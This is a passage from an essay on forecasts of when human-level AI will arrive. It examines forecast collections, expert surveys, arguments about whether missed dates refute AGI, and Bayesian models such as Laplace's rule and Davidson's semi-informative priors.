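The groups differ a lot. Half of the people outside the field expected to wait more than 75 years, compared with one in twelve of the AGI researchers. But Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The collection has only 13 forecasts by AGI researchers, so 54% is seven forecasts, and the 13% for "others" is probably just one.

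Armstrong still saw a clear tendency in every group except the "others" to predict dates 10 to 25 years ahead more often than any other dates. The tendency is weaker than in the original paper, because 36% of the forecasts now fall in a fifteen-year band, while the same share fell in a ten-year band in the uncorrected data. Among AI researchers who did not specialize in general intelligence, almost as many expected to wait more than 75 years as expected to wait 10 to 25.

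### Who publishes a forecast

The groups may differ because AGI researchers know something that others do not. They may also differ because people who expect AI soon have more reason to work on it. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out that this selection effect can make a whole field too optimistic even if nobody in it uses a biased method.

Suppose nine students guess how long human-level AI will take, and their guesses are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90 years. If the true wait is 50 years, they are right on average. But if only the four who expect it within 40 years go into AI, the average forecast in the field is 25 years, half the true wait. If a new class makes the same guesses ten years later, its recruits' forecasts will also average 25 years, and the field will seem to repeat itself even though none of its members have changed their minds.

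Someone who expects human-level AI in 2100 also has less reason to write an article about it than someone who expects it in ten years, just as the doubters of the 1960s had less reason to publish than Simon and Minsky. To estimate how much this skews published forecasts, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, who answer more or less anonymously and only when asked. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and half gave roughly the same dates. For instance, AI researchers interviewed by the blogger Alexander Kruel had a median of 2062, while comparable public statements had a median of 2051. For AGI researchers, the interviews gave a date two years earlier than the statements.

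AI Impacts put the overall difference in this comparison at around a decade. In a separate assessment of accuracy, it guessed that voluntary statements give dates less than a decade too early, and that forecasts from a population selected for optimism are about two decades too early. These are rough estimates from small samples, and Kruel's interviews are included on both sides of the comparison. If the estimates are about right, much of the gap between an AGI researcher who says twenty years and an ordinary AI researcher who says forty could arise because people who expect AGI sooner are more likely to choose to work on it.

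Another weakness of the collection is that most of it came from a few circles of people. AI Impacts reduced the 95 forecasts to 65 by removing duplicates, survey summaries, entries that were not about general AI, and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years. Muehlhauser then sorted the 65 by origin. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from Kruel's interviews of 2011 and 2012, in which Shane Legg gave his forecast for the 2020s. These three groups account for about 70% of the 65 forecasts.

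The way people searched for forecasts may explain this pattern. The people who collected them worked with MIRI, which had created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. One of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been active on a mailing list that the futurists used. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers with other contacts, in machine learning for example, would have found a fairly different set of forecasts, and he advised against drawing strong conclusions from the pattern of dates. The interviews make it especially hard to tell whether predicted dates recede, because more than a third of the forecasts come from a two-year period and can show only what people thought at about the same time.

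### Whose dates have receded

Subject to that warning, the collection as a whole gives some evidence that the predicted dates moved later over time. AI Impacts took each statement as naming a year from which human-level AI was more likely than not. On that reading, forecasts made before 2000 had about the same waits as later ones, and the correlation between the year of a forecast and the predicted wait was slightly positive, at 0.13. If forecasters had kept predicting the same dates, later forecasts would have had shorter waits and the correlation would have been negative. The typical wait was about thirty years rather than twenty.

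The six forecasts made before 1980, however, all had waits below the median, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time, the same as six coin tosses all landing heads. The founders predicted human-level AI within a couple of decades, and when it did not come, later forecasters predicted longer waits.

The AI researchers' median date moved from 1988 in forecasts made before 2000 to 2051 in later ones. The median for the "others" moved later by about as much, from 2036 to 2101, though only three of their forecasts date from before 2000. The futurists' median hardly changed, going from 2031 to 2030, so it came closer as the years passed. One possible reason is that many futurists, like Moravec and Kurzweil, calculated when computers would match the brain, and the resulting date stays the same unless someone changes the inputs. The samples are too small to be conclusive, with eight futurists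 before 2000 and six afterwards, and seven and sixteen AI researchers. Many of the AI researchers in the earlier group also made their forecasts very early, which exaggerates the contrast.

Surveys offer a better test, because they reach people who would never have published a date. By 2022, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*, researchers had carried out 19 surveys on HLMI timelines. The oldest is a 1972 survey reported by Donald Michie. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* puts that survey's median at fifty years. Most of the ten later surveys it compared had shorter medians, commonly twenty to forty years. Michie's median is approximate, since his respondents apparently had no options between 20 and 50 years, but it does not fit the idea that experts have always predicted twenty years.

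In 2016, AI Impacts began its own series of surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. It defined HLMI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The table gives the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving, according to the combined answers. The dates are from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, and the numbers of respondents are from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

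| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 (published September 2026) | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Experts surveyed in 1972 and 2016 both put human-level AI about half a century away. The predicted date receded, as in the joke, but the gap was much longer than twenty years. The 1972 group's estimate of fifty years pointed to about 2022, and the 2016 group's estimate of 45 years pointed to 2061, so the date moved 39 years later over 44 years. The two surveys used different definitions and asked different kinds of researchers, so the match is rough.

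Since 2016 the date researchers predict for HLMI has moved earlier. In 2024 they put HLMI 18 years away. It would have been 37 years away if they had stuck to 2061, and the date would have been 2069 if they had always said "45 years". Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the date moved twelve years earlier. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the change as thirteen years because they count the 2022 date as 2060. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives a wait of 37 years, which makes the date 2059.

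Each survey had a new set of respondents, so some of the change between surveys may reflect who answered. For the latest one, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It then removed responses from people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals that supplied the names.

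The exact years also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, both steps require judgement calls. These choices could easily produce a difference of two years, like the one between the 2016 and 2022 results. The nineteen-year difference between 2061 and 2042 is harder to explain that way.

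The surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation, and the answers were much later. The 50% date was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024, so it has also been getting closer. It may have moved further away before that. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answer in 2016 for the "full automation of labor" was 100 years, or about 2116, but that figure is a plain median of the answers and may not be comparable with the later ones. The 2024 date for all occupations is 56 years after the HLMI date, so experts say "about twenty years" or "about seventy-five" depending on which question they get. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large.

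The HLMI waits of 24 and 18 years both fall inside Armstrong and Sotala's band of 16 to 25 years, but they are part of a decline from 45 years. Someone who had seen only the 2023 or the 2024 survey would have missed that decline and taken the result as proof that human-level AI is always twenty years away. The same caution applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in 2026. It gives a median expert forecast of 2050 for AGI, provided that it arrives before 2100, and a median of 2047 among superforecasters (people with exceptional records on earlier forecasting questions). Those dates are 24 and 21 years away, but forecasts collected only once cannot show whether the dates are receding. They will have receded if, for example, the same expert panel gives 2055 in 2031, when that date will also be 24 years away.

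Metaculus shows movement over shorter periods because people can revise their forecasts there at any time. In early 2026, its median date for AGI was about 2033, seven years ahead, on less strict criteria than those in the expert surveys. Some of the site's AGI dates moved later during 2025 and 2026. A date that moves a year later every year stays equally far away, as in the joke, though here the distance is much less than twenty years. One or two years of such movement are too few to tell a lasting pattern from an ordinary correction. Demis Hassabis's forecast, by contrast, became earlier, from 2030 at the earliest in December 2025 to 2028 or 2029 in October 2026.

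Even an unbiased forecaster's predicted date can recede year by year. Suppose a forecaster believes that human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already been trying. With that hazard rate, the chance that it arrives within twenty years is 50%. Each year that it doesn't arrive, the forecaster's 50% date is still twenty years away. The forecaster is consistent, but the assumption that years of failure carry no information about the hazard rate is doubtful.

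## What a missed date does and does not refute

Some critics treat years of failure as evidence that human-level AI will never come. Their argument has five steps:

1. Researchers predicted that human-level AI would exist by certain dates.
2. Those dates passed without it.
3. The predictions were therefore false.
4. If predictions that something will happen keep turning out false, it will never happen.
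5. Human-level AI will therefore never be built.

The first two steps are true of most of the founders' forecasts, though some, such as McCarthy's "five to 500 years", have not yet expired. The third step follows if the forecaster named a firm deadline, but not if they gave a 50% chance by a certain year.

The fourth step is false. Forecasts in the late 1950s that machines would soon read printed pages failed, but ordinary phones can now do this. A weaker version may still be true, that repeated failure makes "never" more probable. How much more probable depends on why the forecasts failed.

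### Dated and undated claims

The absence of human-level AI at the end of 1985 refuted the claim "human-level AI by 1985", but no finite wait can refute "human-level AI at some time", because the machine could always come later. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, used the term "strictly existential" for statements that something exists, with no limit on where or when. A single example proves such a statement, but a failed search can't disprove it, since nobody can search the whole world for all time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example that failing to see a unicorn in one place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere.

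The claim that human-level AI will never arrive has the opposite problem, because one such machine would refute it but no amount of waiting could prove it. Only the arrival of human-level AI or the end of humanity could settle the dispute, so another fifty years could pass without either side conceding.

No wait, however long, can refute the claim that human-level AI will eventually arrive, so the claim's survival past 1985 or 2000 is not evidence for it. John Pierce complained at the 1961 panel about a "wonderful tendency" to discuss future events that nobody can prove will not happen. Brooks (2017) objects similarly to arguments about AI so advanced that nobody knows its limits. He imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who would have no idea how it worked, so he could not know that it needed recharging or that it couldn't turn lead into gold.

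A good explanation for a missed forecast leads to a new prediction that can be tested. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it had to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Popper contrasted such cases with Marxism, whose defenders, he thought, explained away capitalism's survival without saying what to expect instead. A forecaster who says that computers were too slow, and names the speed that will be enough, is doing what the astronomers did. One who only replaces 1985 with 2005 has made a new claim that can fail, but has given no reason to trust the second date more than the first.

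Believers can also let evidence count against the undated claim by giving it a probability, which can fall without reaching zero. Popper would have objected, because he held that evidence never makes a theory likely. But anyone who has to plan for human-level AI needs to know how likely it is. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of its arriving before 2100 at over one-half. If nothing else changes, each year without it should lower that probability. Believers also need positive reasons for the probability they start with.

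### What human brains show

Chalmers offers one such ground, which he calls the emulation argument:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to natural laws.
2. People will be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour.
3. An emulation of the brain would be human-level AI.
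4. Unless something prevents people from using this ability, there will therefore be human-level AI.

He expects this "before long", by which he means within centuries.

If the first premise is true, human-level intelligence is physically possible, because brains already have it. Anyone who rejects the premise has to hold that the mind depends on something beyond the brain's machinery, as Horgan's appeal to the mystery of the mind perhaps suggests. Other philosophers have objected to the third premise because an emulation might behave intelligently without understanding anything. That objection matters less here, since human-level AI is defined by the work it can do.

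The second premise is harder to defend, because something can be physically possible and still be too difficult for people to build. In 1961 Claude Shannon accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain if the brain is a machine. But Muehlhauser quotes him adding that the imitation might run far more slowly than the original, and that someone would first have to describe the brain exactly and in full detail, which nobody could do. Brooks illustrates how much work that involves with the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. By 2017 scientists had known its wiring for some thirty years, yet a project to simulate the worm was still, by its own account, less than halfway there. Brooks believes that AGI is possible in principle but wonders whether people are smart enough to build it.

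The evolution of human intelligence only partly answers this doubt. It shows that intelligence is possible, because even a brain that evolved by extraordinary luck is a physical object, but it doesn't by itself show that intelligence was easy to find. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, therefore point out a gap in the argument that engineers, who have some foresight, should be able to do what evolution did with none. If evolution produced intelligence on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> of the planets that have life, everyone who wonders how hard it was would still live on a planet where it happened.

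Shulman and Bostrom also estimated the computing power needed to repeat the evolution of nervous systems within a year. Their estimate was between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10<sup>16</sup>. At the rate computers were then improving, a century of progress would barely reach the low end. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would make the task 10<sup>5</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup> times easier. They still concluded that evolution should raise people's confidence that human-level AI is feasible, because the biological record rules out many of the specific ways intelligence might have been extremely hard to evolve.

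The other positive reason to expect human-level AI is that research continues. Research improves the odds only while it lasts, and people may stop before they succeed. Chalmers lists disasters, lack of motivation and active prevention as possible reasons. For example, a nuclear war could destroy the necessary technology, or people could decide that such machines would be a bad thing. Prinz (2013) notes that the likelihood of Chalmers's forecast of machines far beyond human intelligence depends on how likely these obstacles are. The likelihood of human-level AI depends on them too.

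The chance of eventual arrival is therefore the product of three probabilities: that human-level AI is physically possible, that people are able to build it if it is possible, and that they keep working until they succeed. Someone who puts these at 99%, 90% and 90% should give eventual arrival about an 80% chance. Missed dates bear mainly on the second probability, because they may show that the work is harder than people thought. They don't weaken the argument that human-level AI is physically possible because brains are physical systems.

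### Arguments that it can never be built

Several writers have tried to show that human-level AI is impossible, regardless of the forecasts. The oldest of these arguments uses the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of axioms and rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable and cannot prove its own consistency. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that this made machine intelligence impossible.

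John Lucas and Roger Penrose developed the best-known version of this argument, which *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) summarizes as the claim that people can see that some statements are true even though a formal system cannot prove them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains how the argument applies to machines. A computer follows formal rules, so if people can recognize that those rules are consistent and the computer cannot prove it, people know something that the computer cannot.

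The standard reply is that the brain is intelligent without violating Gödel's theorem, and Muehlhauser notes that Taube never seems to explain why a machine couldn't be too. Lucas would answer that the mind is not a machine. But to show this, he needs people to recognize that whatever rules would describe their own reasoning are consistent, which takes much more than recognizing that simple arithmetic is consistent. Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism, but thinks it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build machines that use the same processes. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that the consistency of arithmetic can be proved within arithmetic if consistency is defined differently from Gödel's formula. How much this weakens Lucas's argument depends on whether one accepts the new definition, which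 the older replies don't require.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) accept that the mind is physical but argue that AGI is impossible. They say that computers run algorithms, which carry out mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a person living in the world. Their argument relies on non-ergodic processes, in which an average over many cases can be a bad guide to what happens in a single case over time. Their example is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, money grows by 5% a round, but a player who starts with $100, wins once and loses once has $90. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so a program trained on past data has no guarantee of coping with what comes next. They also reject simulating a brain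 from physics, because nobody could measure the starting state of its roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles.

That is a serious obstacle to an exact copy, but Chalmers's argument requires only a simulation that behaves roughly the same way. People also learn from limited experience and then face new situations. The argument therefore depends on whether engineers must be able to model a mind before they can build something that works as well as one. Evolution produced brains without a model, which suggests that engineers may not need one either.

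In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that learning human-like behaviour from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows beyond what is feasible. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found that the proof covers learning from arbitrary data. Human behaviour is not arbitrary, since a person's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The same reasoning would imply that computers cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although they already do. Guerzhoy adds that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable either.

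None of these arguments uses the forecasting record, so their soundness does not depend on whether Simon, Minsky or anyone else missed a date.

### When failure is evidence of impossibility

Mind Matters' *Futurism Doesn't Learn from Past Experience* suggests that AI may turn out to be "another perpetual motion machine". Hopes for those machines faded once physicists understood work and entropy. Unlike a list of failed inventions, the law of the conservation of energy, which Popper restates as "There is no perpetual motion machine", explains why every past design failed and rules out designs that nobody has tried. No known law rules out human-level AI. Human-level intelligence also already exists in billions of human brains, whereas nobody has found a perpetual motion machine in nature.

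Other failures come from a poor method. The periodic table implied that hafnium, the element with atomic number 72, existed, but according to Popper, every attempt to find it failed until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties. The early failures in AI look more like these failed searches than like attempts to build a perpetual motion machine, since Dreyfus's most successful criticisms were of the programming methods of his day.

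A run of failures can still be evidence that something is impossible if the attempts covered most of the ways it could be done. Suppose a three-digit padlock is equally likely to be working or jammed. Someone who has tried 900 of the 1,000 codes without success should now think it ten times as likely to be jammed as working, because a working lock would have stayed shut only one time in ten. If they had instead tried the same 50 codes eighteen times, they would also have failed 900 times, but the odds that the lock works would have fallen only from 1:1 to 19:20.

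The number of missed dates for human-level AI shows how often people made predictions, not how many methods researchers tested. If ten people predict that a padlock will open by noon, they have not tried any codes. Researchers had still left much untested by 1980. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published proofs about the limits of simple neural networks, and according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, funding for the approach soon shrank to almost nothing. Even a good method might have failed on the slow computers of the time. A failure today, with far more computing power and more methods in use, is stronger evidence against eventual success than a failure in 1965. But nobody has a list of all the possible methods, so we don't know what share of them researchers have tried.

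### Never, not near, and ignoring the forecasts

To show that human-level AI will never arrive, critics need either a law that rules it out, as the laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion, or evidence that researchers have tried most of what could work. They could also argue that people will give up or be wiped out first, but that would require evidence about politics and war, not old predictions.

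Missed dates don't refute an undated claim that human-level AI will arrive, but that is no argument against the claim that it is not near. "No human-level AI before 2100" has a deadline, so a machine built in 2099 would refute it and the end of the century could confirm it. The existence of brains doesn't refute it either, because brains show that human-level intelligence is possible but not when people will build it. Brooks is consistent when he says that AGI is possible in principle and very far away. Missed dates can support his view if they show that the remaining work is harder than forecasters assumed.

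Missed dates bear most directly on the conclusion that we should ignore the forecasts, because that conclusion is about the forecasters. But someone could ignore every forecast since 1957 and still think human-level AI will probably arrive, because the emulation argument doesn't rely on any forecast.

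## How belief should change as years pass without success

Each year without human-level AI is evidence about when it will come, whether or not anyone had predicted it for that year. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely success was that year, which nobody knows, so people assume a pattern of chances across the years and work out how each failure changes it. Whether the chance for the coming year then rises or falls depends on which of two common patterns they assume.

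### The letter in the desk

In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) study the problem using the example of a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk, and if it is, it is equally likely to be in any of the desk's eight drawers. Someone searches the drawers one by one. The problem is to work out, after each empty drawer, how likely the letter is to be in the desk at all and how likely it is to be in the next drawer.

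Bayes' rule answers both questions. Let n be the number of drawers, i the number opened so far, and L₀ the initial probability that the letter is in the desk. If the letter is in the desk, the chance that the first i drawers are empty is (n − i)/n. If it is somewhere else, they are certain to be empty. The overall chance of i empty drawers is therefore:

L₀ × (n − i)/n + (1 − L₀) = (n − i·L₀)/n

The first term on the left is the part that comes from a letter in the desk. Dividing it by the total gives L, the chance that the letter is in the desk after i failures:

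L = L₀(n − i)/(n − i·L₀)

The n − i unopened drawers share this chance equally, so the chance S that the letter is in the next drawer is:

S = L₀/(n − i·L₀)

| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Falk and colleagues call L the long-term hope function and S the short-term hope function. L falls and S rises with each empty drawer, until they are equal at the last one. Counting gives the same result, as it did for the woman at the bus stop. At the start, the letter is equally likely to be in any of ten places, eight in the desk and two elsewhere. After seven empty drawers, three places are left and only one is in the desk, so the chance that the desk holds the letter is one in three.

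The geneticist Raphael Falk described having both reactions at once. He was expecting a call from his dean between ten and eleven while he inspected bottles of fruit flies, and he had to put the flies to sleep with ether. If the phone rang during an inspection, the flies would wake up and escape. By half past ten he thought it less likely that the dean would call at all, yet he was more nervous about starting another bottle, and both reactions are justified by the formulas.

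The exception is a searcher who starts out certain. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes has no doubt that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, so each empty bust makes him more hopeful about the next. If L₀ is 100%, L stays at 100% however many busts he smashes. Someone who was certain in 1956 that human-level AI would arrive by a given year would be in the same position until that year ended.

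### How people answer the question

Falk and colleagues gave the desk problem, and an equivalent one about a late bus, to 61 students from a university and high schools in Massachusetts. Each student answered one question about long-term hope and one about short-term hope. Some versions asked for probabilities and others only for the direction of change.

Thirty-five students correctly judged that the long-term hope falls, and 27 that the short-term hope rises, but only 12 got both right. Seven judged that both fall, treating a letter that was less likely to be in the desk as also less likely to be in the next drawer. Nobody gave a fully correct set of numbers for either problem.

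In about two thirds of the 122 answers, the students kept one of the probabilities fixed. Some insisted that the chance of the letter being in the desk was still 80% after seven empty drawers. Others kept each drawer at 10% and subtracted ten percentage points from the desk's total for every empty drawer. Falk and colleagues suspect that the students thought of the probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, although it describes what the searcher knows. Many had also learned in statistics classes that earlier coin tosses don't affect later ones, and they applied that lesson to the desk, where it doesn't hold.

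Students did better on a version of the desk problem in which the letter was certainly in one of ten drawers, two of them locked, so they could see that the missing 20% was in the locked drawers. A third of 54 new participants solved it. In a further group of 109, 44% solved the long-term version and 67% the short-term one. None of these 163 people then solved the bus problem, although it has the same structure.

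The students answered on paper with nothing at stake, so the results are weak evidence of how carefully experts reason. But arguments about AI can contain the same mistakes. A believer who says that decades of failure have no bearing on whether human-level AI will ever arrive is keeping the 80% fixed. A critic who argues that it is less likely ever to arrive, and therefore less likely to arrive soon, reasons like the seven students who lowered both answers.

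### A hundred-year window for AI

Gwern Branwen, a writer who put the chapter online, pointed out that checking every year for AI is the same kind of search, with years in place of drawers. Suppose that in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, someone gave human-level AI an 80% chance of arriving within a hundred years, with each year equally likely. The remaining 20% is the chance that it arrives later or never. By the end of 2025, seventy of the hundred years had passed without it.

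The chance that it arrives in one of the thirty remaining years is:

L = (0.8 × 30)/(100 − 70 × 0.8) = 24/44 ≈ 55%

The chance that human-level AI arrives in the next year is 0.8/44, or about 1.8%, up from 0.8% in 1956. Over the next ten years, the chance is 18%.

This forecaster has lost much of their confidence that AI will arrive by 2055, but they should now think it more than twice as likely to arrive in any given year as they did at the start. On these assumptions, forecasters can rationally keep expecting AI soon, even after decades of disappointment, though people sometimes mock them for it.

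The yearly chance rises only because the forecaster assumed an end date. They spread 80% of the probability over a fixed number of years, so as years pass without success, the remaining probability is spread over fewer years. If they had spread the same 80% over two hundred years, the yearly chance would have risen only from 0.4% to 0.56%, and the chance for the next ten years would be 5.6% instead of 18%.

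The hundred-year window also produces a strange result at its end. If human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2054, the calculation gives it a 3.8% chance of arriving in 2055. It gives no answer for 2056, because the forecaster never said how much of the other 20% was for later years. Nobody has shown that AI research has a last possible year for success, the way a desk has a last drawer.

### A constant but unknown chance

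Falk and colleagues also consider a searcher who forgets which drawers they have opened and may open the same one again. This search can continue indefinitely, and each failure lowers both the chance that the letter is in the desk and the chance of finding it on the next search. After seven failed searches of the original desk, the first chance is 61% and the second is 7.6%, down from 10%.

For AI, the equivalent assumption is that the chance of success is the same every year but unknown. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described this in 2012 as a coin tossed once a year, with an unknown chance of landing on "AI". They counted 56 years without success. If the chance were 10% a year, the probability of that many failures in a row would be 0.3%. If it were 1%, the probability would be 57%, and if it were one in a million, almost 100%.

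The failures are therefore strong evidence against a yearly chance of success so high that AI should have arrived long ago, but they barely help to distinguish an expected wait of two hundred years from one of two million.

Turning this into a forecast requires a prior over the possible coins. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace supplied a famous one when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He treated every value of the unknown chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. On that assumption, the probability of n failures in a row, averaged over all the possible values, is 1/(n + 1), and the probability of n + 1 failures is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance that the next attempt fails too. The chance that it succeeds is therefore:

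1/(n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, after seventy years without success, the chance of human-level AI in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%, and the chance over the next ten years is about 12%.

The rule starts from a prior that was far too optimistic for 1956. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within the first ten. Even Simon's 1960 forecast, one of the boldest of the period, was for success within twenty years. The prior will still make today's estimate too optimistic unless the failures since 1956 outweigh it.

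### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, developed the best-known alternative in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and learns each year only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI has not arrived. He defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

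Davidson keeps the constant but unknown yearly chance and replaces Laplace's 50% with a first-trial probability, f, that he chooses using other evidence. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is:

1/(1/f + n)

Over the next t years it is:

t/(1/f + n + t − 1)

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. With f = 1/300, seventy years without success lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, and the chance of success over the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%.

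| Assumption in 1956 | Chance in the first year | Chance in the year after 70 failures | Chance over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% spread evenly over 100 years | 0.8% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 80% spread evenly over 200 years | 0.4% | 0.56% | 5.6% |
| Laplace's rule | 50% | 1.4% | 12% |
| Davidson's formula, f = 1/100 | 1% | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| Davidson's formula, f = 1/300 | 0.33% | 0.27% | 2.6% |
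| Davidson's formula, f = 1/1000 | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

The lower the first-trial probability, the less failures reduce the estimate. Davidson illustrates this with a traveller who spends ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If the traveller first gave rain a 1/2 chance each day, the estimate falls to 1/12. If they started at 1/50, it falls only to 1/60, because they expected ten dry days. Seventy years without AGI are equally unsurprising to someone who started at 1/300, since success within 299 years had only even odds.

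Besides the first-trial probability, the calculation needs three inputs. One is the start time, the point from which failures count as evidence. Davidson normally uses 1956. Another is the definition of a trial, which so far has been a calendar year. The last is the number of "virtual successes", which controls how fast the estimate falls. With v virtual successes the formula becomes:

1/(1/f + n/v)

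The name comes from treating the prior as a record of earlier attempts. Laplace's rule, for example, adds one imagined success and one imagined failure to the real trials, then takes the share of successes. For the same first-trial probability, a larger v means more imagined attempts, so real failures change the estimate less.

Davidson chose v by asking which changes in belief seemed reasonable. Suppose f is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success. With v = 0.1, the yearly chance drops to 1/600, which he thought far too large a change, since fifty failures would not be very surprising. With v = 10, it drops only to 1/105, and a hundred failures would lower it only to 1/110, which he thought too small a change. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly used 1, as the simpler formula does.

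### Choosing the first-trial probability

The first-trial probability affects the result more than any other input. Davidson estimated it using four reference classes, which are groups of past or present cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

| Reference class | Suggested yearly chance | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
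| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson listed eleven advances in the class he found most informative, and they took a median of 75 years. Such a list overrepresents successes because people remember the fields that reached their goals. He tried to correct for this in his cautious estimate by giving a field a 25% chance of reaching a central goal within a hundred years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300.

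The technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 are a check on the method. If it gave every ambitious project a high yearly chance of success, it would predict an implausible number of transformative inventions in the following decade. The chance of AGI also can't exceed the chance that at least one transformative technology is developed. But Davidson counted only two past transformative technologies, and perhaps neither had effects as large as AGI would. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, from AI Impacts, but he doubted that solving one is much like building AGI.

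He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. That gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, if it had not arrived by the end of 2020. At the ends of the range the chance is 1.5% and 8.9%. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary by a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the first-trial probability itself as 4%. That seems to confuse it with the chance by 2036.)

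Davidson calls all four arguments weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His reviewers suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. A forecaster who gave most weight to those would start with a much lower probability. Davidson also proposes checking the method against technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but leaves that for future research. Without such a test, there is little reason to trust 1/300 over 1/100 or 1/1000.

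### Counting researchers and computing power

Calendar years are a crude measure of research effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as one trial. If that total grew at 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research from 1930 to 2014, the forecast would be the same as with calendar years. But he estimated that AI research had grown faster, by about 11% a year.

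At that rate, each calendar year contains about two and a half times as many trials as a typical year of research. The 64 years up to 2020 count as about 159 failed trials, and the 16 years up to 2036 contain about 40 more trials. The chance of success by 2036 is then 40/(300 + 159 + 39), or about 8%. This is double the earlier forecast, because the added future trials raise the chance of success by more than the added past failures lower it.

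He also tried counting each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop a single AI system. This gave a central estimate of a 15% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 2% to 25%. The result depends heavily on future spending. He considered a cautious case in which the most expensive training run costs $100 million by 2036 and an aggressive one in which it costs $100 billion. The estimate is also higher because he gave half the weight to models that start counting failures only once computers are powerful enough, so earlier decades barely lower it.

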